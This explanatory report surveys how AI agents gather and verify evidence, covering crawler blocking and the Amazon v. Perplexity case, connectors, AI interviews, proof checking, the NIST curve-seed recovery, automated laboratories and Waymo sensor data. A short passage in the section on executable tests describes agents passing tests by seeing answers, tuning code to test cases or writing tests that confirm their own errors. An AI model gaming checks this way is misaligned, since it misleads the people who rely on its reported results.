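The oldest way for a site to turn away crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) is robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers should stay off which pages. The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. A network block is stronger because the site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, does not send the page. Many sites also use tests meant to tell people from programs.

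Many more sites restrict crawlers that collect training data than restrict crawlers for ordinary search engines. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) gives the share of the top million websites whose robots.txt files fully excluded each crawler in August and September 2025.

| Crawler | Main purpose | Sites excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPTBot | Training | 10.6% |
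| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | Training | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Training | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | Visits for a user | 6.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude-Web | Visits for a user | 6.1% |
| Perplexity's crawler | AI search | 6.0% |
| Googlebot | Ordinary search | 4.0% |

Individual groups of sites differ widely from these averages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that fewer than 60% of the top 500 news publishers blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers. The restricted sites also tend to have more of the text that developers want. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a finding that, by April 2024, robots.txt restrictions covered just over 5% of the text in major training collections but more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

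Network blocks don't show up in these files. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found that 7% to 15% refused automated browsers. In Zhang's October test, sites in the top 10,000 refused 17.1% of page requests. The two studies used different programs and counted different error codes, so their figures can't be used to show a trend.

However, refusals have probably increased since 2025 because Cloudflare changed its default settings. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and now sorts automated visits into search, agent and training. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains have blocked training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, while allowing search crawlers. Site owners can change these settings.

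Websites sometimes block AI agents by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's human-verification checks stopped Meta's assistant, Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. The property site Zillow has also acknowledged that its defences sometimes block agents it permits.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that robots.txt rules against AI agents were less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites. An agent that follows these rules may therefore see a worse selection of news than a person does. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the misinformation sites seemed to rely relatively more on active blocking.

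### Paying for access

A site can also charge for access. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl scheme, the server responds to a crawler's request with a price instead of the page, and the crawler can repeat the request and agree to pay. Other companies sell licences. Yelp, for example, admits only agents whose operators license its data, according to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, a French summary of reporting by The Verge.

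*terms.txt* argues that a site can't use robots.txt to state a price or conditions for using a page, because the file can only allow or disallow a crawler. The paper proposes a protocol for consent and compensation instead. But Chen, Canini and colleagues identified a weakness in any charge per visit. If a service keeps a copy of a page and uses it to answer other people's questions, the publisher is paid for one visit and can't tell how many answers the page was used for.

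### Visits for a user and crawling for training

Training crawlers collect pages for developers to train models on, while an agent working for a user usually needs one page immediately because the user is waiting for an answer. Visits by agents working for users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

Developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these visits. OpenAI says it may not, because a person starts each visit. Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for visits on a user's behalf. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. Chen, Canini and colleagues found in their server logs that only Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt. Their test sites allowed every crawler, so it's unclear from the logs whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a refusal, but a fetcher that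 never reads the file can't detect one.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American court case about agents acting for users concerns Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise this, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The judge held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the user had agreed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

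On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The judges accepted that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. They concluded that the user was accessing the site, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim.

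The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary ban, and the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. A court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a shop from its developer's own servers. The judges also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract, which could matter a great deal. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that scraping public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but then lost on contract grounds and accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

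On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling didn't prevent this, because a court can find that an agent's visit isn't hacking without requiring a shop to serve it.

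In the latest stage of Amazon's case against Perplexity, a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December. The case therefore hasn't settled whether a user's permission is enough to override a site's refusal.

Other site owners are trying different legal routes. Koenig (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, that a New York judge had let most of Reddit's suit against Oxylabs continue. Reddit alleges that the Lithuanian company scraped data for Perplexity.

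### Who should control access

Supporters of open access argue that users who have the right to read a page or compare prices themselves should also be able to choose software to do it for them. A shop that can exclude every assistant except its own can also make comparison harder. The appeals court gave this argument some weight, writing that a ban would impair consumer choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The judges also worried that such a reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

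Publishers reply that they pay for pages that fewer people now visit. Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, quoted in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), show that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic's. Shops and banks object for other reasons. Amazon argues that it has to filter out agents' views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. JPMorgan Chase objects to agents logging in with a customer's credentials and reading the screen, which it considers insecure.

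The crawling ratios are a good reason to charge for training data, but a weaker reason to refuse an agent that fetches a single page for a waiting customer. The comparison with an ordinary browser fits Comet fairly well, since the user's own browser loads the page, but it fits much less well when a service stores the page and uses it to answer thousands of other people. A fair rule would probably have to depend on what happens to the page after the visit, which a site owner usually can't see.

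### Private records and connectors

The most useful evidence about a user's own affairs is often in their mailbox, files or company databases. Agents can read these through connectors, which are links that the account holder or an administrator approves. To connect a mailbox, the user typically signs in with the email provider and sees a list of permissions, such as reading messages but not sending them. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that represents those permissions, and the agent's software sends it with each request. The user can revoke the token later. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic published in 2024. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

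One user's consent doesn't cover everyone in their records. In the November 2026 blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks through someone's contacts to send invitations. Malcolm works for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. For now, it expects companies to build privacy protections into their products from the start.

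### Checking what users say about themselves

With a connector, an agent can test many claims that a chat system would have to take on trust.

| User's claim | Evidence an agent could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid the deposit in March" | The bank's record of the payment | The payment may have been for something else |
| "I'm the account holder" | A sign-in or an identity check | Someone else may be using the account |
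| "I can approve this contract" | The company's list of signing limits | The list may be out of date |
| "Your colleague promised me a refund" | Emails or a call recording | The promise may have been made in person |

The reliability of a record depends partly on who controls it. A user can delete an email or forward an altered receipt, but can't easily change the seller's ledger. The bank's statement and the seller's ledger are nearly independent sources, so if both show the payment, each supports the other. A confirmation email that the seller's system generated from the same ledger adds little.

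A missing record is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a user bought an item (odds of 4 to 1), and that 90% of real purchases leave a receipt in the user's email. If the agent searches all of the email and finds no receipt, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, because the chance of finding nothing is 10% if the user bought the item and 100% if not. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%. But if receipts are split evenly between two mailboxes and the agent can search only one, the chance of finding nothing after a real purchase is 55%, and the probability falls only to 69%. An agent that doesn't know about the second mailbox will be much too confident that the user didn't buy the item.

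An agent can't verify some claims even with full access to records. Records can show that a user booked a flight, but not whether they intend to take it, how much pain someone is in, or what two people agreed on a walk. In such cases an agent can check whether a person's account fits the surrounding facts, but must otherwise rely on what people tell it.

### Asking people

An agent can now interview far more people than a human interviewer could. Anthropic Interviewer, introduced in December 2025, prepares a set of questions, interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Anthropic first used it to interview 1,250 professionals about their work with AI: 1,000 from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the company interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries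 and 70 languages.

In the first study, about 97% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. This shows that people were willing to talk to the software, but not that their answers were accurate. The professionals described 65% of their AI use as collaboration and 35% as handing over tasks, whereas Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude had found 47% and 49%. The two groups weren't the same people, so the difference doesn't prove that the participants misdescribed their work, but it is a good reason to check testimony against records where possible. The larger sample is still self-selected, since everyone in it used Claude and chose to answer.

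The best evidence that AI-run interviews can draw out useful answers comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. The jobs were in customer service and the interviews followed a fixed list of topics, so the result may not apply to conversations in which the interviewer doesn't know what to ask about.

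Phone calls can reach businesses that publish little online. Google reported in October 2020 that calls by its Duplex system had helped it make more than three million updates to business listings since April. In July 2025 it began offering American users a service that calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability. These calls suit simple facts that the person answering knows directly. A shop assistant can usually say whether an item is on the shelf, but may only be guessing about next week's delivery.

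Experts can fill gaps in the written record, but their unaided opinions aren't always reliable, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested specialists for DeepFact. An agent that consults an expert should therefore send the evidence it has found and ask about a specific point of disagreement. It should also ask how the expert knows, because two experts who rely on the same flawed paper aren't independent sources.

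Some knowledge is difficult to put into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An experienced mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound without being able to describe the difference. An interviewer can recover part of that skill by asking for examples or by asking the mechanic to judge a series of recordings. If nobody has observed a fact, such as whether a newly designed part will crack under load, the agent needs a test or a measurement.

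## Testing claims with code, proofs and laboratory experiments

An agent that can run programs or control laboratory equipment can produce new evidence. To find out whether a newly designed part will crack under load, it can simulate the part, or ask a workshop to make one and load it until it breaks. It can also look for a test that would almost certainly come out differently if the claim were false, whereas a search returns only what people happened to write.

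How much a successful test establishes depends on the kind of test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check on a "verification ladder". A check ranks higher if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and if an agent would find it hard to pass without being right. The table shows five of the eight, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
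|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software confirms every step of a mathematical proof | The formal statement may not mean what its author intended |
| Executable test | A program gives the right output on test cases | Cases that the tests don't cover |
| Physical measurement | An instrument measures how well a film conducts electricity | Whatever the instrument can't detect, and the reason for the result |
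| Human judgment | An expert reviews the design of an experiment | Errors that look plausible |
| A model's own opinion | A model grades its own report | Its own misunderstandings |

Citations and scores from trained grading models come between measurement and human judgment. Agreement among several agents comes just above a model's own opinion.

The order is a rough guide. A careful expert is more useful than a test suite with two trivial cases, and the ranking puts citations above experts only because an agent can influence an expert more easily. Ding and colleagues point out that the ladder grades individual checks rather than whole projects. Suppose an agent finds an equation that predicts new measurements accurately. The predictions have passed an executable test, but the claim that the equation is a law of nature hasn't, because many other equations might fit the same data. Readers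 can easily let the accurate predictions lend credibility to the claim about a law.

### What a proof checker checks

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

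The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. For a matrix with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger matrices, the determinant and the permanent are both sums with one term for each way of picking one entry from each row without using a column twice. They differ only in their plus and minus signs. A matrix with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations for a matrix that size, and the new theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

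In Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid argument however persuasive it is, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or read thousands of steps to find a gap.

People still have to read the definitions. VP ≠ VNP is about calculations that can use any constants, including negative ones, which make subtraction possible. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that the permanent is hard to calculate without subtraction. If the Lean definition of a calculation accidentally allowed only positive constants, the kernel would accept a proof of that much easier result as a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The number system also matters, because in arithmetic modulo 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals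 the determinant and is easy to calculate.

Ding and colleagues point out that a kernel can't judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the informal claim. A reader has to check that, but this is still much less work than checking the proof, because the definitions and the statement are usually far shorter. Lean can also list the assumptions a theorem depends on, which exposes any step its author assumed without proof. Mathematicians can also compare how the two separate Lean versions of VP ≠ VNP state the theorem.

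Few claims outside mathematics and software are precise enough for formal proof. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something that users need.

### Tracing the elliptic-curve seeds

A computation can sometimes settle a historical question on which the written sources are wrong. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that now protect much of the web's traffic. Each curve had a published "seed", a 160-bit number from which anyone could derive some of the curve's parameters. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds but hadn't explained where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could break.

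The best available explanation of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who remembered making them from a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise". He had lost the exact wording and died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for the original inputs, suggested searching for sentences of this kind, and warned that some of the second-hand recollections might be wrong. An agent that could only search the web would have found several articles repeating the story, all based on Solinas's memory.

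In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without giving any hints. The model found the answer in less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), Claude set aside the joke sentence and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It then wrote a scanner that compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds.

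The scanner found a pattern typical of lrand48, a random number generator in the C standard library. Because lrand48 produces 31-bit numbers, the first bit is always zero if a program stores each number in a 32-bit block. A seed has five such blocks. All five would start with a zero in about one in 32 random seeds, but they did in four of NIST's ten. The chance of this happening in at least four of ten random seeds is one in 5,810. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because Claude had tried 34 combinations. If each had a similar chance of producing a coincidence, the chance of at least one coincidence was about one in 170.

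Claude therefore needed a stronger test, and the generator's simple formula made one possible. The generator keeps a 48-bit number, its state, and calculates the next state from the current one:

next state = (25,214,903,917 × state + 11) mod 2^48

For the curves that matter most in practice, the program had used only one byte from each state, which left 40 of the 48 bits unknown. But each state determines the next, so 20 successive bytes contain more than enough information to work out the missing bits. Claude did this with LLL, a standard algorithm for such problems. The formula also works in reverse, so Claude could run the generator back to its starting state. The first 32 bits of that state are a number supplied by the program, and the last 16 are a fixed value. The supplied numbers turned out to be clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

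Claude then ran the generator forwards again and confirmed that each recovered state reproduced all 160 bits of its seed, according to Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA*. A coincidence is practically impossible. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the program always found a seed that NIST or an earlier standard published within roughly its first 7,000 candidates. That gives about 440 billion possible outputs, compared with 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance of a random seed matching one of those outputs is about 3 in 10^37.

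In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking the result with his own program, written in a different language, Go. It starts the generator at a given clock time, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejects candidates that don't produce a valid curve. With the clock time set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. As with a BrowseComp question, checking the answer was much easier than finding it. Valsorda knew the proposed answer, but his check didn't depend on Claude's code, and NIST had published the seeds 26 years earlier.

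The match shows how the program generated the seeds, but not why someone chose these particular ones. Valsorda's program found 21 valid candidates up to the last published seed in each run, but only 10 appear in the standards. He suspects a bug or an undocumented step, but none of the explanations he tried fits well.

A backdoor is still very unlikely. Researchers had described a hypothetical way to choose a weak curve that relied on having about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 options, roughly a trillion times too few. The seed of one rarely used curve, B-163, remains unexplained, as do the starting points that four of the curves use.

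### What executable tests leave open

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The company published code that carries out the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code is expected to take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Anyone with such a server can check whether it recovers a secret key. But the code covers only HAWK-256, so readers have to rely on the mathematical analysis for larger versions.

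An agent can also pass a test because it has seen the answers or tuned its program to the test cases, and its score will look the same as one it earned honestly. Ding and colleagues are wary of tests that an agent writes for its own code. If the agent wrongly thinks that a tax applies to the price after a discount rather than before it, it may write the wrong formula and then a test that expects the wrong result. A better test would use worked examples from the tax authority.

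### From hypothesis to robot and back

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The idea is older than language models. A "Robot Scientist" programme was running experiments on yeast genes in 2004, and in 2019 Benjamin MacLeod and colleagues described a system that made thin films, measured them and used the results to choose the next recipe. Language models can also read papers, propose explanations and write instructions for the equipment.

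OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest experiments of this kind in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method lets scientists produce proteins without keeping cells alive, using a mixture of DNA, material extracted from cells, energy sources, salts and other ingredients. The mixture is expensive, and its many ingredients affect one another.

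A cycle might begin with the hypothesis that the reaction stops early because the mixture becomes too acidic. The model writes recipes with different amounts of a buffer, which keeps acidity stable, along with some unchanged recipes for comparison. Software checks that the laboratory has the ingredients and that the robots can dispense the quantities. The robots then fill the small wells of a plastic plate and leave the reactions to run. The target is a green fluorescent protein, so an instrument can estimate the yield from how brightly each well glows. The model uses these measurements to compare the recipes. If more buffer raised the yield, it might try a cheaper buffer next. If not, it can drop the hypothesis and test another ingredient.

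In six rounds, GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. After three rounds, which took about two months, it had beaten the lowest published cost. The final cost was $422 per gram of protein, about 40% below the previous best of $698. People chose the goal and the protein, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the equipment, and improved the laboratory procedures along the way.

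This is good evidence that a language model can direct a long series of useful experiments. But the 40% figure compares GPT-5's recipe with an earlier published one, so it doesn't show what human experts or ordinary optimisation software would have achieved with 36,000 attempts. The result also covers only one protein, and the recipe may work poorly for others.

The measurements tested GPT-5's recipes more directly than its explanations. A high yield shows that a mixture works, but it could work for several reasons. If extra buffer helps, the cause could be the acidity or some other effect of the added salt. To tell these apart, the agent would have to add the same salt without changing the acidity, or change the acidity in another way. Ding and colleagues see a general weakness here in laboratories run by language models: a model can follow a correct procedure, get a real result and attach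 an unsupported explanation to it.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

A laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. A well-known example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days.

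The A-Lab's targets were compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Models trained on published papers suggested starting powders and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and ground up the product. An instrument then directed X-rays at the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated the target's share of the powder. The A-Lab counted a success if that share was above half. Otherwise, another program used the results to suggest a different recipe.

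Solid-state chemists soon objected to the identifications. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They found that many of the computer's fits to the X-ray data were poor, and that there was a more basic problem with how the predictions treated the arrangement of atoms.

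The predicted compounds were ordered, meaning each element had its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, similar elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered crystal can have almost the same atomic spacing as the ordered version, and therefore almost the same main peaks. The two may differ only in a few weak peaks, or in none that the instrument can detect. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

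Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that it aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did turn computer-generated recipes into solid products with little human help. It gives weaker support to the claim that the compounds were novel, which requires evidence that they aren't disordered versions of known compounds.

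The X-ray match was weak evidence on that point, as a likelihood ratio shows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the main peaks would match the prediction 95% of the time if the powder were the new ordered compound and 80% of the time if it were a known disordered one. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2. The same pattern might still be strong evidence that the powder wasn't just unreacted starting materials. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help tell the two crystals apart, because the same ambiguity would remain.

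The error could also affect later experiments, because a wrongly counted success removed the reason for the A-Lab to try another recipe for that target. Ding and colleagues conclude that success depends on how well a laboratory identifies its products, and that a system has no information about what its instruments can't detect.

A laboratory can test its measurements much as it tests its materials. Before relying on the software, researchers can give it known samples, including disordered crystals that resemble the targets, and count how often it wrongly labels them new. They can also search crystal databases for disordered versions of each target and use a second method with different weaknesses. For instance, neutron measurements can often distinguish elements that look alike in X-ray measurements. In an earlier materials project, Sebastian Ament and colleagues used optical measurements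 to detect changes in a material and a separate structural analysis to identify it. The simpler brightness measurements in protein experiments need similar checks, because an ingredient that glows or blocks light could make a recipe look better or worse than it is.

### When the check is an opinion

Many research claims can't be settled by a proof, test or instrument. Human experts usually have to judge whether an idea is original or an experiment is well designed, and they can notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for. But they also miss a lot. In the DeepFact study, specialists overlooked planted errors in their own fields.

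Experts find it especially hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Ding and colleagues describe a blind comparison from 2024 in which reviewers rated an AI agent's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, researchers carried out ideas from both groups and found that high novelty ratings were a poor guide to the results. Someone may have already tried an idea that looks original and never published the failure, or the idea may be original because it doesn't work.

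A model's opinion of its own work is weaker still. Ding and colleagues cite the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers found in 2023 that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Models have improved a lot since then, but in a 2026 study in the survey, model judges were still less than 55% accurate, and they were worst at verifying evidence. Judges can also favour answers that are longer or resemble their own. DeepFact's checker was far more accurate because it gathered outside evidence.

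A model's predictions are still useful for deciding what to test. An agent that can test 50 of 500 possible recipes has to choose which ones to try, and a mistaken ranking will only waste some experiments as long as the agent uses measurements to determine which recipes work.

### What research agents disclose

Other people can check an agent's result only if its developers publish enough information. Ding and colleagues examined the papers and public materials for 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process, most of them in AI and machine learning.

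| What the developers disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Where people were involved | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected results | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or records of the run | 9 | 38% |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

The first row counts systems in which a person gave input at least once. The other three ran without human help after someone started them.

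Code alone often isn't enough to reproduce a result, because agents make random choices. In an ordinary program, a number called the random seed determines those choices, so running the same code with the same seed should give the same result. The clock times that Claude recovered were random seeds. NIST published the generator's output, but for 26 years nobody outside NIST could reproduce it without those times. For an agent built on a commercial model, even the seed may not be enough, since the provider can change or withdraw the model. A full record of the run then becomes more important, because it at least shows which experiments the agent performed and what they returned.

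An agent can make many attempts with little effort, so it matters how developers select results. Suppose an ineffective method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If an agent tries 20 such methods independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a paper reports only the successful attempt, the result looks like strong evidence. A reader who knows about the other 19 can ask for a fresh test of the method that passed.

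One person did the main coding for the audit, and a second person rechecked ten systems using only the papers' abstracts. They agreed 90% of the time about released materials, but only 60% about novelty checks and result selection. Nobody tried to run the published code, so the 83% figure measures how often code was available, not how often it worked. The percentages are imprecise because the audit covered only 24 systems.

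Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues surveyed, nine used their results to choose the next step. Seven of these relied on an internal score or benchmark, and the developers of another hadn't released evidence that its loop worked as described. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that didn't use a language model, chose what to try next based on an outside measurement. The survey concentrates on research done in software, where such measurements are rare. It doesn't include GPT-5's work at Ginkgo, which appears to meet the same standard as CAMEO, since measured protein yields guided each new round of recipes.

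## Observing the physical world through vehicles, robots and sensors

Laboratory instruments measure prepared samples, but on a road or in a factory, the thing an agent needs to measure may be moving or partly hidden, and the agent may have less than a second to act on the result. Driverless cars are the largest test of whether software can handle these conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities.

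### From a reading to an estimate

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 267 billionths of a second has travelled 80 metres, so the object is 40 metres away.

Sensor readings contain two kinds of error. Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next, while bias pushes every reading the same way. Engineers look for bias by measuring a known distance, such as that to a target exactly 40 metres away. If the sensor gives 40.3 metres on average, the software can subtract 0.3 metres from later readings. Engineers call this calibration too, though it concerns a sensor's readings rather than a model's confidence.

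When two sensors measure the same distance with independent noise, the best way to combine them is an average that gives more weight to the more precise one:

estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

uncertainty = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, the typical sizes of their random errors. Suppose radar measures the distance to a barrier as 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a camera measures it as 44 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The radar reading gets four times the weight of the camera reading, so the combined estimate is (40 + 11) / 1.25 = 40.8 metres. Its standard deviation is about 0.9 metres, slightly lower than the radar's.

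Averaging does nothing about a bias that the sensors share. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) and its software handles every reading a tenth of a second late without correcting for the delay. The barrier is then 3 metres closer than any of the sensors indicates. For the average of n equally precise readings:

expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

With a bias of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the typical error is 3.2 metres for one reading and 3.0 metres for the average of a hundred. But software that doesn't account for the delay would calculate an uncertainty of only 0.1 metres for that average. Treating web pages that copy the same mistake as independent sources also makes the uncertainty look too small.

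The car also has to keep its estimate up to date, often with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. Half a second after the estimate of 40.8 metres, the car should be 15 metres closer, so the filter predicts 25.8 metres. It raises the uncertainty a little, say to 1 metre, because the car's speed isn't known perfectly. If radar now gives 25.0 metres, also with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the new estimate is halfway between the two, at 25.4 metres.

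The car needs more than a distance to identify an object. Its neural networks compare the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections with examples from training, and estimate the probability that the object is a traffic cone, a pedestrian or a plastic bag. The car can use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities with later readings, as with the closed bridge. It must also interpret objects together, since a row of cones can close a lane that is physically empty.

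An agent should sometimes keep its existing belief when its sensors lose sight of something. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car set off without a new signal once the junction ahead looked clear, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Losing sight of the officer was about equally likely whether or not the order to stop still applied, so it was no evidence that the order had ended. Waymo found that its software had not retained the instruction, and it finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

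### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had. Crashes causing a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

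Waymo's own safety researchers did this analysis, using a method they had published in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2025 version is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The researchers counted Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require the company to file. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city.

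They also adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made a separate comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This excluded trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

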